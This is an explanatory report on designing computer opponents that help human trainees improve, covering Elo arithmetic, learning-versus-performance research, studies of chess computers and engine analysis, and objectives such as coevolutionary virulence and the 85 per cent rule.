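# Designing AI Opponents That Teach Rather Than Win

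## What a training opponent is, and how skill is measured

A training opponent is an adversary meant to improve the person who plays against it, as sparring partners have long done in boxing and fencing. In this report, the opponent is a computer program, like those in chess software, video games, fighter simulators and practice negotiations, and the person is the trainee.

A chess player rated 1,400 is a little below the 1,500 that the US Chess Federation once aimed at for an average club member. This player can practise against a program that never loses to them, one that always lets them win, or something in between. The first is free to download, and the second would take an afternoon to write. The opponent in between needs designing, and its designer has to decide what it should do, move by move, so that the player plays better chess in three months' time. People who build programs to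 win tournaments don't face that question.

To answer that, a designer needs to know how a program behaves when it plays only to win, and needs a way to tell whether the trainee has improved, which is harder than it sounds.

### Programs that play to win

A win-maximizing opponent always picks the move it estimates is most likely to win. The classical method in chess is minimax. The program lists its legal moves, the possible replies to each, its own answers to those replies, and so on to some depth. A formula then scores each final position by which side stands better. The program works backwards from these scores, taking the highest available on its own turns and the lowest on the other side's.

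Suppose move A is worth −5 to the program if the trainee finds the one strong reply and +3 otherwise, while move B is worth 0 or +1. Minimax values each move by the trainee's best reply, so A is worth −5, B is worth 0, and the program plays B. It would do the same against a player rated 1,400 who would miss the strong reply nineteen times out of twenty, because minimax doesn't account for the trainee's actual skill.

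Choosing a move by exploring continuations in this way is called tree search, because the continuations branch. With about thirty legal moves in a position, two moves by each side already give some 800,000 sequences. Practical programs therefore skip branches that cannot change the choice and search the rest more deeply.

A policy is the rule a program uses to choose its action in each situation. Minimax search is a policy, and so is playing any legal move at random. Playing the best move nine times in ten and a random one otherwise is also a policy, and it makes a crude opponent of intermediate strength. A designer does not have to choose the policy that wins most often.

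Reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding the results of its actions, can also produce policies. In chess, the reward might be +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and training shifts the policy towards moves that tended to precede wins. This takes an enormous number of games, so the program usually plays against itself or its earlier versions, which is called self-play. Self-play also means the program always has an opponent of about its own strength, which a human trainee doesn't have unless somebody builds one.

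A curriculum, for a person or a learning program, is a planned order of tasks or opponents, usually from easier to harder. A schedule that suits a program may not suit a person, because a program can play a million games without getting bored or losing skill between sessions.

### Putting a number on playing strength

The 1,400 is an Elo rating, after Arpad Elo, the Hungarian-American physics professor and chess master who devised the system. From two ratings one can compute the score that one player should expect against the other:

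expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent − player) / 400))

A win counts as one point, a draw as half and a loss as nothing. For a trainee rated 1,400 facing an opponent rated 1,600, the exponent is (1,600 − 1,400) / 400 = 0.5. Ten to the power 0.5 is about 3.16, so the trainee's expected score is 1 / (1 + 3.16), or about 0.24 points per game.

After each game the rating moves by K × (actual score − expected score), where K sets the largest possible change. With K at 32, a common value for ordinary players, the trainee's prospects look like this:

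| Opponent's rating | Expected score | Expected points from 20 games | Rating change after a win | Rating change after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 0.85 | 17.0 | +5 | −27 |
| 1,400 | 0.50 | 10.0 | +16 | −16 |
| 1,600 | 0.24 | 4.8 | +24 | −8 |
| 1,800 | 0.09 | 1.8 | +29 | −3 |

The formula also shows why the two extreme programs are poor tools for measuring skill. Against a program rated 2,800, the level of the very best human players, a player rated 1,400 should expect about 0.03 points from a hundred games. After improving to 1,500, the same player should expect about 0.06. The score will almost certainly be zero in both cases, so the results won't show the 100-point rating gain. A program that always loses hides the gain too, because the player scores 100 both times.

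An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it can be higher than the chance of winning. A score of 0.50 could mean that each side wins half the games or that every game is a draw. Ratings compare players only within the pool where they earned them, so a program rated 1,600 from games against other programs may not play like a 1,600-rated member of the trainee's club. Weaker players win somewhat more often than Elo's original model predicts, so the 0.09 in the bottom row may be a little low.

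The main problem with using Elo ratings in training is that they lag behind a player who is improving. Elo assumed that a player's performance varies from game to game around an average that changes only slowly, but training is meant to change that average. If the 1,400 player has really reached 1,500, the rating with K at 32 needs about fifteen games to close half the gap, and chance results make it noisy in the meantime. Mark Glickman's Glicko system, from 1995, at least gives each rating a figure for how reliable it is.

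### Performance is not learning

Suppose a trainee plays the same chess program every evening for a month and goes from scoring a quarter of the points to scoring half. They may have become better at chess or just learned that program's habits.

Psychologists distinguish performance from learning. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) uses "performance" for the temporary fluctuations that can be observed during practice or straight after it, and "learning" for the relatively permanent changes that support retention and transfer. *Mental Model of Human Learning* (Pan and Bjork, 2020) defines retention as the maintenance of knowledge and skill over weeks, months or years. Transfer is the ability to apply them in situations that differ from those of the training. A chess player who learned to spot a knight fork in March would show retention by still spotting it in June,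 and transfer by spotting it against a stranger in an opening the program never played.

The distinction between performance and learning matters because the two don't always rise together. The classic demonstration is an experiment that Shea and Morgan published in 1979, which *Contextual interference* (Lee and Simon, 2004) describes in detail. When one of three coloured lights came on, participants had to pick up a tennis ball, knock over three of six small wooden barriers and put the ball back, all as fast as they could. Each light called for a different set of barriers. Everyone did 18 trials of each version, 54 in all. One group finished all the trials of one version before starting the next. The other group got the versions in a shuffled order, never with more than two of the same version in a row.

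During practice, the blocked group was faster and improved more quickly. Half of each group then took retention tests after ten minutes, and the other half after ten days. The shuffled group was faster at both delays, whether the test was blocked or shuffled. It also did better on new barrier patterns that neither group had practised. A trainer who chose between the two methods by practice times would therefore have chosen the worse one.

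People had been doing that for decades. Lee and Simon describe a 1919 study by Pyle in which participants sorted 150 cards a day into numbered compartments. One group used one layout for fifteen days and a second layout for the next fifteen. The other group switched layouts every day and was slower almost throughout. Pyle concluded that people should form one set of habits before starting on the other. He did not test the participants later, so the study could not show which group had learned more.

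There are two explanations for why shuffling helps. The first is that a person who repeats the same movement can keep the plan for it in mind, while a person who switches must rebuild the plan each time, as the later test also requires. The second is that mixing the tasks lets the learner compare them and so remember each more distinctly. Lee and Simon think both may be true. They also point out that Shea and Morgan's graph averaged the early trials of all three versions together, which hid what happened when the blocked group changed tasks and made its improvement look smoother than it was. In a similar experiment that Lee and Simon plotted trial by trial, the blocked group got abruptly worse at trials 19 and 37, where new patterns began.

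The benefit of shuffled practice is much less certain outside the laboratory. *High contextual interference improves retention in motor learning* (Czyż, Wójcik and colleagues, 2024) pooled 54 studies that compared shuffled with blocked practice and tested people at least a day later. The advantage of shuffling was 0.63 standard deviations (a measure of the spread between individuals) overall and 0.92 in laboratory studies, which is large. In applied settings such as sports lessons it was 0.23, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero and disappeared without three outlying results. Another way of pooling the same applied studies gave 0.35, also not significant. For transfer, *The effect of contextual interference on transfer in motor learning* (Czyż, Wójcik and Solarská, 2024) found an advantage of 0.75 in laboratories and a non-significant 0.34 outside them. Most of the underlying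 studies were of weak quality, and nearly all the research on children took place in applied settings, so it is hard to tell whether age or setting makes the difference.

Individual field studies can still show the reversal. In *Contextual interference effects on volleyball serve acquisition*, a controlled trial with physical-education majors, the group that practised in blocks had the best total score at the end of training, 1,307 against 1,144 for the randomized group. On the transfer test, the blocked group fell to 951, while the randomized group scored 1,174.

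So this evidence is not enough to tell the 1,400 player that shuffled practice will improve their chess by some known amount. The tasks were mostly key presses, throws, golf strokes and serves, which are very different from a game against an opponent who responds. A designer needs only the weaker claim that results during practice can be a misleading guide to learning, which is better supported. Soderstrom and Bjork find the same gap between practice results and learning in vocabulary study, geometry problems and several other kinds of practice. They also find that learners tend to mistake good practice results for learning and may prefer the less effective method because of it, so a designer can't solve the problem by asking trainees which opponent is helping most.

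### Games that adapt to the player

Video game designers worried about a different problem, that players would get bored if a game was too easy and give up if it was too hard. As early as 1975, Midway's arcade shooter *Gun Fight* gave a player who had just been shot an extra object, such as a cactus, to hide behind.

The clearest early statement of the idea is by Chris Crawford, who managed research at Atari until March 1984 (*Creative Computing*, 1984). In *The Art of Computer Game Design* (1982), he argued that a typical player's score should rise smoothly and steadily with time spent playing. This required designing a series of related games, from beginner's level to expert. Ideally, the game would move the player up by itself, adding advanced features "as the computer recognizes proficient play", but Crawford admitted that players more commonly had to declare their own level.

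In 1982, Crawford's practical problem was making computer opponents strong enough. Tree search could produce "passable" chess, checkers and Othello players, but few other games suited it, and the computer side in Crawford's own wargames needed at least twice the human's forces to put up a fight. Chess programmers now have the opposite problem of weakening a program to suit a player rated 1,400 without making it useless.

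Crawford also considered how players respond to losing, which happens often in any game. Players give up if they blame the controls or decide that the game demands superhuman skill, but they try again if they can see a correctable mistake of their own. An unbeatable chess program is poorly suited to encouraging another attempt, because a 1,400-rated player who loses to it often cannot tell which move was the mistake.

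Later games used dynamic difficulty adjustment, which automatically changes the difficulty of a game or opponent in response to how the player is doing. *Zanac*, a 1986 shooter, matched its difficulty to the player's skill, rate of fire and the current state of their ship. *Resident Evil 4* (2005) adjusted the enemies' behaviour and toughness according to a hidden grade from 1 to 10. On the normal setting, the grade started at 4 and could range from 2 to 7. The purpose was generally to keep people playing. *Crash Bandicoot* slowed its obstacles for players who kept dying, which its lead designer, Jason Rubin, said was meant to help weaker players without changing the game for better ones. Those players could then get past an obstacle without learning to time the jump.

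Adaptive training systems use much the same machinery, but they are judged by what the trainee can do afterwards, which changes what difficulty is right. Guadagnoli and Lee's 2004 challenge point hypothesis builds on the idea that some difficulties slow people down in practice but help them learn. Under this hypothesis, the useful amount of difficulty depends on the individual learner. By Crawford's test of a smoothly rising score, Shea and Morgan's blocked schedule would have been the better design, even though it led to poorer retention.

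An adapting opponent also changes what a score means. Suppose a program keeps the 1,400 player at half the points, and over three months has to raise its own strength from 1,400 to 1,550 to do so. The trainee's score stays the same, and the improvement shows only in the program's strength setting. That setting still measures performance against just one program. Finding out whether the trainee now does better against people at the club requires games against them, preferably some weeks after the last practice session.

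## Deciding whether the opponent should play at full strength

The easiest opponent to give the 1,400 player is a strong chess engine on its default settings, so a designer ought to know whether that would do any harm. The evidence from people is mildly reassuring. Access to machines that play to win seems to have made chess players slightly better overall, though a little worse at punishing other people's mistakes. But none of the studies in this section compared how much trainees learned from an unbeatable program and from a well-matched one. A sensible default is an engine stronger than the trainee, weakened for the games and returned to full strength for reviewing them.

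An opponent can play to win without playing far above the trainee. The first chess computers sold in shops picked the best move they could find, but they played at an amateur level. A modern engine also picks the best move it can find, and it beats the world champion. Both are win-maximizing opponents, but the 1,400-rated player could have a close game with the early computer and would lose easily to the modern engine.

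### Chess computers in Western Europe and the Soviet Union

The first commercial chess computer, the Chess Challenger, went on sale in the West in 1977. Soviet players could hardly get one until about 1989, because no Soviet firm made a competitive machine and a Western trade embargo on electronics blocked nearly all imports. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka) uses this twelve-year difference in access to estimate how much the machines helped the players who could buy them.

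The paper's introduction describes data on more than 50,000 players and 1.6 million tournament games from 1970 to 2000. The results come from the smaller set described in its data section, about 20,000 players and 500,000 games, and the main analysis covers 19,285 players.

The method is a difference-in-differences comparison that tracks each player's rating from year to year, adjusts for age and calendar year, and tests whether ratings rose more in the region that had the machines. If Western players had gained 20 points over some period while Soviet players of the same ages gained 9, the estimate would be 11 points. The comparison removes the effect of any constant difference between the regions, such as the quality of Soviet chess schools.

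The estimated gain was about 11 Elo points, which by the Elo formula raises a player's expected score against a former equal from 0.500 to 0.516. The timing is also consistent with an effect of chess computers. The regions showed no systematic difference before 1977, Western players pulled ahead between 1977 and 1989, and the gap closed once Soviet players could buy chess computers too. A general Western advantage would have had no obvious reason to disappear then. But much else changed in the Soviet Union around 1989, including how freely its players could travel to tournaments, and the study's design can't fully separate the effects of those changes from the effect of chess computers.

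Gaessler and Piezunka compared players' ratings with that of the strongest machine on sale each year and found that the benefit went mainly to players rated below the machine. When they deliberately overstated the machines' ratings by 250 or 500 points, the effect shrank and often became indistinguishable from zero, as expected if the benefit depends on the machine's actual strength relative to the player's.

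Human partners also mattered. The benefit was about a quarter smaller in countries with one standard deviation more chess events per player. Players with access also entered fewer tournaments, perhaps because some had been entering mainly for the practice.

Other measures also point to improvement, but its size is less clear. Gaessler and Piezunka ran 21 million tournament moves through Stockfish, a very strong open-source chess engine, to measure how far each fell short of the best available move. With access to chess computers, players' moves came closer to the engine's choice by an average of 0.36 hundredths of a pawn, with a standard error of 0.30, so the true effect could easily be zero. But in games between Western and Soviet players, access raised the chance of winning by six percentage points, much more than an 11-point rating gap would produce.

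The imprecise result deserves some weight, because ratings wouldn't change if everyone in an isolated pool improved equally. Gaessler and Piezunka trust the ratings because Soviet and Western players often met at international tournaments. But in a technical appendix, they call Elo unsuitable for comparing players across decades and continents, a problem the engine-based measure avoids.

Early chess computers always opened with the same move when they played white, so people practising against them usually took white themselves. If this practice caused the gain, their tournament play should have improved more with white than with black. It improved by 0.71 hundredths of a pawn with white and 0.38 with black, which makes the causal explanation more believable, although the difference was not statistically significant.

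### Punishing other people's mistakes

Players with access to chess computers gained less from an opponent's blunder. Gaessler and Piezunka studied games between Western and Soviet players, and counted a move as a blunder if it was in roughly the worst tenth by the engine's measure. The table shows the change in the chance of winning, in percentage points, compared with a player without access whose opponent did not blunder.

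| | Opponent did not blunder | Opponent blundered |
|---|---|---|
| No access to chess computers | 0 | +32.4 |
| Access to chess computers | +7.7 | +37.3 |

An opponent's blunder was worth 32.4 points to a player without access to the machines and 29.6 to a player with it. Players with access were still more likely to win in both kinds of game, so they had improved at chess overall, but somewhat less at taking advantage of blunders.

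Gaessler and Piezunka's explanation is that people blunder because they are tired or distracted, and machines don't, so someone who trains against a machine sees fewer sudden lapses and gets less practice at spotting them. The data fit this explanation but do not test it directly, since nobody recorded how many blunders each player met in practice. An early machine of amateur strength made mistakes too, but it was deterministic and would tend to repeat them, and learning one program's mistakes is poor preparation for noticing unexpected ones. The journal version, *Training with AI* (2023), still concludes that these players did not learn to exploit human mistakes.

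This probably matters more to the 1,400 player than to the study's players, whose ratings started at about 1,800. Games between 1,400 players are often decided by someone leaving a piece undefended, and an engine at full strength never does that by accident. A trainee who plays only the engine could become careful about their own pieces but lose the habit of checking the opponent's. Gaessler and Piezunka suggest that a training program might work better if it sometimes made human-like blunders. Designing those blunders is a separate problem, because random bad moves aren't enough.

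### What the machines' settings would change

The chess-computer study is not evidence for full-strength opponents. It measures access by whether a player lived in a region where the machines were sold, and has no data on who owned one, how often they used it, or how they set it.

The first of these gaps probably makes the estimate too low. In a 1987 survey for the manufacturer Hegener+Glaser, about 1.5 million of an estimated 9 million West German chess players had a chess computer. Tournament players were presumably keener than average, but many must not have had one. If a third of tournament players had used a machine and the rest had gained nothing, an average gain of 11 points would mean a gain of 33 for those who used one.

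The settings are a bigger problem for a designer. Many chess computers had selectable playing levels, which mostly limited how long the program could think. The Chess Challenger 10 was named for its ten levels. Gaessler and Piezunka do not discuss levels, and they measure strength by the rating of the strongest machine on sale that year. A player rated 1,900 counts as having a superior machine available if some model on sale was rated 2,000, even if the player owned a cheaper one or played at a level where they won half the games.

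The result supports the view that a program should be able to play better than the trainee. A program that tops out at 1,500 has no setting that will challenge a 1,900 player, whereas one that can play at 2,400 has several. The study does not show that the top setting teaches the most.

Chess computers also gave players more than an opponent. Gaessler and Piezunka quote Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who grew up in Russia without strong computer sparring partners. Alongside sparring, he mentions opening books, game collections and perfect play in some endgames. Later programs could also annotate a game and point out each mistake. Some of the 11 points may therefore come from analysis and reference material rather than from losing to a strong machine.

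The study has an advantage over most research on practice in that it measures transfer. It judges players by their tournament games against other people, often years after the machines arrived.

### Three programs that never lost

In *Skilled like a Person*, Rattermann and Epstein (1995) had people play against unbeatable programs, but only eight paid college students took part. They played tic-tac-toe, a reversed version in which three in a row loses, and achi, where each side places four pieces on a nine-point board and then slides them one at a time into the empty point. Each game had its own program, which always made a best move and chose at random among equally good ones, so its play varied.

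All three games end in a draw when both sides play perfectly, so a draw was the best result a student could get. Students moved on to the next game after seven draws in a row or 25 contests. Seven of the eight students managed seven straight draws at tic-tac-toe, four at achi, and two at the reversed game. Together, the eight students played 196 of a possible 200 contests of the reversed game.

So people can learn to avoid losing to a perfect opponent, at least in a game small enough to solve. The students talked aloud as they played. A quarter of the principles voiced by the four fastest learners, who needed the fewest contests, were about looking ahead. The four slower learners relied most on defence, which made up 30 per cent of their principles, and one described "just kind of responding" to the program's moves.

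That remark sounds like a trainee who has stopped planning and only reacts, which is roughly what one would fear from an overwhelming opponent. But Rattermann and Epstein wanted to know whether people reason like Hoyle, Epstein's game-learning program, and weren't testing training methods. They had no group playing a weaker opponent and no later test, and the slower students might have played reactively against any opponent.

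The set-up also left part of each game unpractised. After playing, the students rated a list of 17 principles, including taking a winning move whenever there is one. The programs never allowed a winning move, so students couldn't practise that principle. A student who could draw every game against the program might still have missed a simple win against a friend. Gaessler and Piezunka found a similar problem with blunders, but it was much less extreme because the early chess computers sometimes lost.

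Epstein's later paper *Building a Worthy Opponent* lists a strong opponent among the things that matter in a good trainer, citing experiments on learning programs. Those experiments do not show how a person would respond to the same opponent.

### Keeping the strong engine for the review

A player rated 1,400 can play someone else and then use a full-strength engine to find where the game went wrong, so the engine doesn't have to be the opponent.

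Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, studied people who request computer analysis of their games on Lichess, a free non-profit chess site. After a game, a player can have Stockfish grade every move and show the best alternative. Lichess shows that someone requested an analysis but not who, so Riedl and Bogert used only games against openly labelled computer players (bots), where the request almost certainly came from the human player. They collected up to the first 50 of these rated games for each of 52,251 people.

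The bots had an average rating of 1,693, against 1,589 for the people, who lost 57 per cent of the games. Stockfish was rated 3,641, so high that Magnus Carlsen at his peak would expect to win about 12 games in 1,000 against it. This is close to what a designer might choose on purpose, with a beatable opponent for playing and a superhuman one for reviewing.

Riedl and Bogert measured improvement by scoring the accuracy of each game from 0 to 100, using Stockfish's evaluation of every move. The total number of games a player had analysed did not predict later accuracy. However, each loss they had analysed predicted about 0.05 points more accuracy in later games, and each win about 0.05 points less. The same pattern held in players' games against people. These effects are small, since accuracy typically varies by about 6.5 points between games, and twenty analysed losses would predict a gain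 of only about one point.

Players choose which games to review, so if those who review their losses improve more than those who review their wins, the reviews may not be the cause. Players determined to improve are more likely to study their own blunders, and also more likely to solve puzzles, read books and concentrate during the next game. Their accuracy would rise even if the analysis taught them nothing. Tiredness or boredom may also lead a player both to lose carelessly and to skip the review.

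Riedl and Bogert try to remove this self-selection statistically. They first predict whether a player will ask for analysis, using the player's past use of the feature, a sign that they know it exists, and the number of games other people analysed that day, which falls when the site has technical trouble. Neither should itself improve anyone's chess. The part of a player's behaviour that this prediction does not explain stands in for motivation. When they add it to the model of later accuracy, along with a similar correction for losing, the effects of analysing wins and of analysing losses both fall to zero.

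The zero estimate also needs some caution. Keen players probably discover the analysis button sooner than casual ones, so past use may reflect motivation as well as awareness. If so, the correction could miss a real benefit or leave some bias in place. The main models also cover only 8,304 of the players. Riedl and Bogert could not measure how carefully anyone read the analysis, so clicking through it in ten seconds counts the same as studying it for half an hour with a board. Their study is good evidence that making a superhuman reviewer available does little by itself, but weaker evidence about a coach who insists that the trainee work through each loss.

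The two studies also differ on who benefits. Gaessler and Piezunka found that weaker players gained more from chess computers, and that ratings spread out less in the West than in the Soviet Union during the 1980s. Riedl and Bogert found that each analysed game predicted more improvement for stronger players than for weaker ones. The players were in quite different situations, since the weaker players of the 1980s were tournament players short of partners, whereas anyone on Lichess can find a game in seconds. Access to an opponent may help most where opponents are scarce, while understanding an engine's analysis takes some skill.

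Evidence from professional Go players, at the other end of the skill range, is more encouraging. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Players argued over why it had made its moves, so *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) describes AlphaGo as less than ideal learning material. From late 2017, open-source programs and review tools let players see the estimated chance of winning for each candidate move, try a different move and see how much it lowered that chance. According to Treacy (2025), in *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go*, researchers at the University at Albany and Seoul National University analysed nearly 750,000 moves and found that professionals made better decisions when they drew on strategies suggested by such a program. These players had years of training and could often work out the reason for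 a move once they saw its value.

An experiment on beginners could avoid the self-selection problem by assigning the feedback at random. Zhang and MacLellan (2022), in *(A)I Will Teach You to Play Gomoku*, planned one for gomoku, in which players try to get five pieces in a row. They trained an expert program by self-play, with the method behind DeepMind's AlphaZero. In a pilot it beat or drew with all seven people who tried it. The plan was to recruit 90 people online and split them into three groups for 15 minutes of practice:

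- One group would learn only whether they had won or lost.
- Another would get a score for each move, and hints on request, in a review after the game.
- The last would get the same scores and hints while playing.

Everyone would then play five test games without help, against programs of increasing strength. The idea of a post-game review came partly from three months at a local Go club, where Zhang and MacLellan saw teachers go over finished games with novices but never saw them give hints during play.

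The experiment is well suited to testing feedback, but designers should not expect it to settle how strong an opponent should be, because it varies the feedback and not the strength of the practice opponent. The test also comes straight after practice, so it would measure performance more than learning. Hints are a particular risk because a player who asks for one on every move will draw with the expert program without understanding anything.

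Zhang, Wang and MacLellan (2025) presented the working tutor in *(A)I Can Play Gomoku* and said they had shown the feasibility of using such a program to improve human learning. The team says on Georgia Tech's project page, also titled *(A)I Can Play Gomoku*, that it used the tutor in an experiment on feedback and its timing, but gives no results there. Until there are figures for the three groups, the tutor shows only that such a system can be built, not how much it teaches.

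### Losing every game

A full-strength opponent might also fail because the trainee gives up. Crawford thinks players try again when they can see a mistake they could correct, but this is a designer's judgement, and the studies above offer only indirect evidence on it.

The most useful evidence comes from Lichess, where players asked for analysis after about 21 per cent of wins but only 11 per cent of losses. The odds of reviewing a loss were about 23 per cent higher for each standard deviation of skill. Weaker players, who would lose most heavily to a full-strength engine, are therefore also the least inclined to review their losses.

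An unbeatable engine could still teach more if reviewing losses is what helps. If the 1,400 player keeps to the average habits through 100 games, they would review 11 losses against an engine that always wins. Against a program they beat half the time, they would review between five and six losses and ten or eleven wins. But this comparison assumes that the player keeps playing and is as willing to review the hundredth straight defeat as the first. The Lichess players lost only a little over half their games, so their habits are weak evidence about people who lose every game.

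Riedl and Bogert find signs that players explore less, but this is associated with feedback rather than defeat. Players who had asked for more engine analysis were more likely to repeat an opening they had used in their last five games. Across the site, the variety of openings fell in the 15 days after updates to the analysis feature and rose after other updates. Riedl and Bogert concede they can't rule out that some of this is healthy, with players dropping bad openings for better ones. Still, a trainee with a narrow repertoire practises in fewer kinds of position.

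Lee Sedol's reactions to AI could support either side of the argument over full-strength opponents, so they settle little. After losing to AlphaGo, he told reporters that the program "made me realize that I must study Go more", according to Scientific American. When he retired in 2019, he gave as one reason that AI had become an opponent nobody could defeat. He was also a champion with a career at stake, which makes his situation very different from that of a casual club player.

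A fair test would assign trainees at random to an engine at full strength or to one near their own level, give both groups the same reviews, and record who was still playing after three months and how well they played. Some parts of this design have been used before. In a doctoral thesis, Peelle (1971) had fifth- and sixth-grade children play two variants of Nim, a game of taking objects from a pile, against a computer. The children chose the computer's level before they started. For some, the program then stayed at that level, while for others it moved step by step towards perfect play. Some could also reset the level after any game, so a child who had picked too strong an opponent did not have to keep losing to it.

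## Writing down the opponent's objective

A coach can ask a human sparring partner to give someone a useful workout and leave the details to the partner, but a program needs a number to maximize. A search program scores positions by that number, and a reinforcement learning program receives it as a reward. Designers usually choose winning as the objective, but for the 1,400-rated player they have at least five alternatives.

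The objective closest to the designer's purpose is the trainee's improvement, but measuring it takes hundreds of games, so it cannot guide the opponent from one game to the next. The most practical choice is to aim for a particular score for the trainee and check separately, every few weeks, whether the trainee is improving. Most of the evidence on these objectives comes from programs that learn, and only some of it applies to people.

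### Winning

A win-maximizing opponent has the simplest objective:

reward = chance of winning + ½ × chance of drawing

An objective that rewards the opponent only for beating the trainee does not measure what the trainee learns. It stops being useful for training when the opponent wins so consistently that the results no longer distinguish better learners from worse ones. Researchers who evolve programs call this disengagement.

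Their method, competitive coevolution, breeds two populations of programs against each other. Programs that score well against the other population have more offspring, with small random changes. Cartlidge and Bullock, in *Caring versus Sharing* (2003), describe how this fails when every member of one population beats every member of the other. All the losers score zero, so a program that nearly won has no more offspring than one that lost badly. The winners all score the maximum, so selection can't favor any of them either. Both populations then change at random, and good strategies decay.

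The advantage does not have to be large. In an earlier experiment, Cartlidge and Bullock (2002, *Learning lessons from the common cold*) gave one side a built-in advantage, and the two populations lost contact for nearly 400 generations. With a bigger advantage, they lost contact almost at once and never regained it.

Disengagement also happens when the opponent is too weak. *TextCraft* (2026) trains language models at a strategy game by having them play scripted bots, then having a separate teacher write them a handbook from those games. One model, Luna, won every training game against a bot called Rush from the second generation on, so the teacher saw only wins. With its final handbook, Luna won 44 of 80 games against a panel of other models. Training against a defensive bot led to 63 wins, and training against a mixture of four bots led to 50. But two other bots led to only 23 and 19 wins,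 so an opponent the model always beats can still be better for training than a badly chosen one. Each condition had just one training run per model, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

Disengagement is less complete for a person than for an evolving program. The program learns only from its score, while the 1,400-rated player can see that they lost a knight on move 12 last week and held out until move 50 this week. Disengagement is a bigger problem for the designer, who can't tell from a run of zeros which version of the opponent teaches more.

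### Winning a set share of games

Cartlidge and Bullock took their remedy from disease. A parasite that kills its host quickly may not spread, which is one reason the common cold is mild. Programs in coevolution usually do best by winning as often as possible, and Cartlidge and Bullock rewarded them for winning somewhat less. In the 2002 version, an opponent earned the most when the learners won 25 per cent of their games. The 2003 version has an adjustable formula:

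f(x, λ) = 2x/λ − x²/λ²

Here x is the opponent's score divided by the score of the best opponent in the current generation, so the best always has x = 1. The setting λ (lambda), called virulence, runs from 0.5 to 1. The formula equals 1 − (1 − x/λ)², so the reward reaches its maximum of 1 when x equals λ and falls on either side.

| Opponent's relative score x | Reward at λ = 1 | Reward at λ = 0.75 | Reward at λ = 0.5 |
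|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

At λ = 0.75, an opponent that beats everyone earns 2/0.75 − 1/0.5625 = 0.89, exactly as much as one with half its score. Even the small gap between 0.89 and the maximum of 1 decides which opponent reproduces, because these experiments hold small tournaments and let only the fittest entrant reproduce.

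Cartlidge and Bullock tested the formula on a simple problem called Counting Ones, in which two strings of 100 zeros and ones compete and the string with more ones wins. All strings started as all zeros. A population of 25 learners played a population of 25 opponents, and each string faced five random strings from the other population per generation. A mutated position was equally likely to become a one or a zero in a learner's string, but became a one 75 per cent of the time in an opponent's string, which gave the opponents a permanent advantage.

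With λ = 1, the populations disengaged twice in a typical run, the second time from about generation 250 to 500. The learners drifted back to about 50 ones and the opponents to about 75, which is what mutation alone would produce. Cartlidge and Bullock then repeated the run with the same random numbers but switched to λ = 0.75 at generation 250, and the second disengagement did not occur. When they used 0.75 from the start, the populations never disengaged and both reached a higher standard. These are single runs chosen as typical, but they report the same pattern over a range of mutation rates and tournament sizes.

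If λ is lowered further, the populations stay closely matched but tend to stagnate below the best possible strings, because neither side is under enough pressure to improve. Cartlidge and Bullock concluded that λ should change during training, but in 2003 they had no successful way to automate this. The best setting also depends on the game. In their second problem, a matching game, opponents with λ = 1 pushed learners into narrow strategies that worked on only half of the game. At λ = 0.5, learners developed strategies that could handle both halves.

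The designer of a single chess opponent has to change the formula, because a population of one always has x = 1. The simplest change is to let x be the share of points that the program takes from the trainee. With λ = 0.75, the program should take three-quarters of the points. By the Elo formula, an opponent for the 1,400 player would need a rating of about 1,590 to do that.

This objective specifies how often the program loses but not how, so an opponent that leaves its queen undefended in every fourth game would also satisfy it while teaching very little. A trainee can also lower the opponent's level by losing on purpose.

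### Hitting a target success rate

The objective can also be a success rate for the trainee's individual decisions. The best-known target is 85 per cent, and it has an exact derivation. Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues (2019), in *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning*, consider a learner that sorts items into two classes, such as clouds of dots drifting left or right. Each item carries a true amount of evidence, Δ (delta), which is large for easy items. The learner perceives Δ plus random noise and answers wrongly when the noise outweighs the evidence. Its skill, β (beta), is one divided by the standard deviation of the noise, so a more skilled learner has less noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, then

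error rate = F(−βΔ)

where F(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

The learner improves by gradient descent, which means adjusting itself in the direction that reduces its errors fastest, by an amount proportional to how steeply they fall. The most useful item is therefore the one whose error rate falls most steeply as skill rises. Leaving out the minus sign, that steepness is

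Δ × p(βΔ)

where p is the height of the bell curve. Very easy items make p almost zero, because the learner already gets them right. Very hard items make Δ almost zero, because better perception can't help much when there is hardly any evidence to perceive. Since p(βΔ) is proportional to exp(−β²Δ²/2), differentiating the product with respect to Δ gives a multiple of 1 − β²Δ². This is zero when βΔ = 1. The error rate at that point is F(−1), or 15.87 per cent, so the best success rate is about 84 per cent, which Wilson and colleagues round to 85.

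Because βΔ has to stay at 1, the items should get harder as the learner improves, but the success rate stays the same. The peak is fairly flat. By the same expression, training at a 75 per cent success rate gives 89 per cent of the maximum rate of improvement, and training at 95 per cent gives 70 per cent.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- Every item has two possible answers, one of them right.
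- The learner improves by gradient descent, one item at a time.
- Practice shrinks the noise without changing its shape.
- The noise follows a bell curve. Two other shapes, with more frequent extreme values, give 82 and 75 per cent.

A learner that remembered everything and combined its evidence by the rules of probability would have no best difficulty in this sense, because the order of the items wouldn't affect what it learned.

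Wilson and colleagues confirmed the rule in simulations of two artificial neural networks and of a model of how monkeys learn to judge moving dots. They did not test it on people, but they called for such a test. The University of Arizona's *Learning is Optimized When We Fail 15% of the Time* nevertheless presented the finding as one about people. According to Medical Xpress (2019), Wilson would not go so far as to say that students should aim for a B average.

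A chess designer might apply the rule by having the 1,400-rated player score 85 per cent of the points. By the Elo formula, this requires a gap of 400 × log₁₀(0.85/0.15), or about 300 points, so the opponent would be rated 1,100. But the rule applies to single decisions, and a game contains many. Suppose each player makes 40 decisions in a game and whoever makes fewer mistakes wins. If the trainee gets 85 per cent of decisions right and the opponent gets 90 per cent right, the trainee will score only about a quarter of the points. If the opponent also gets 85 per cent right, the trainee will score half. Both games satisfy the rule, but neither opponent would be rated 1,100.

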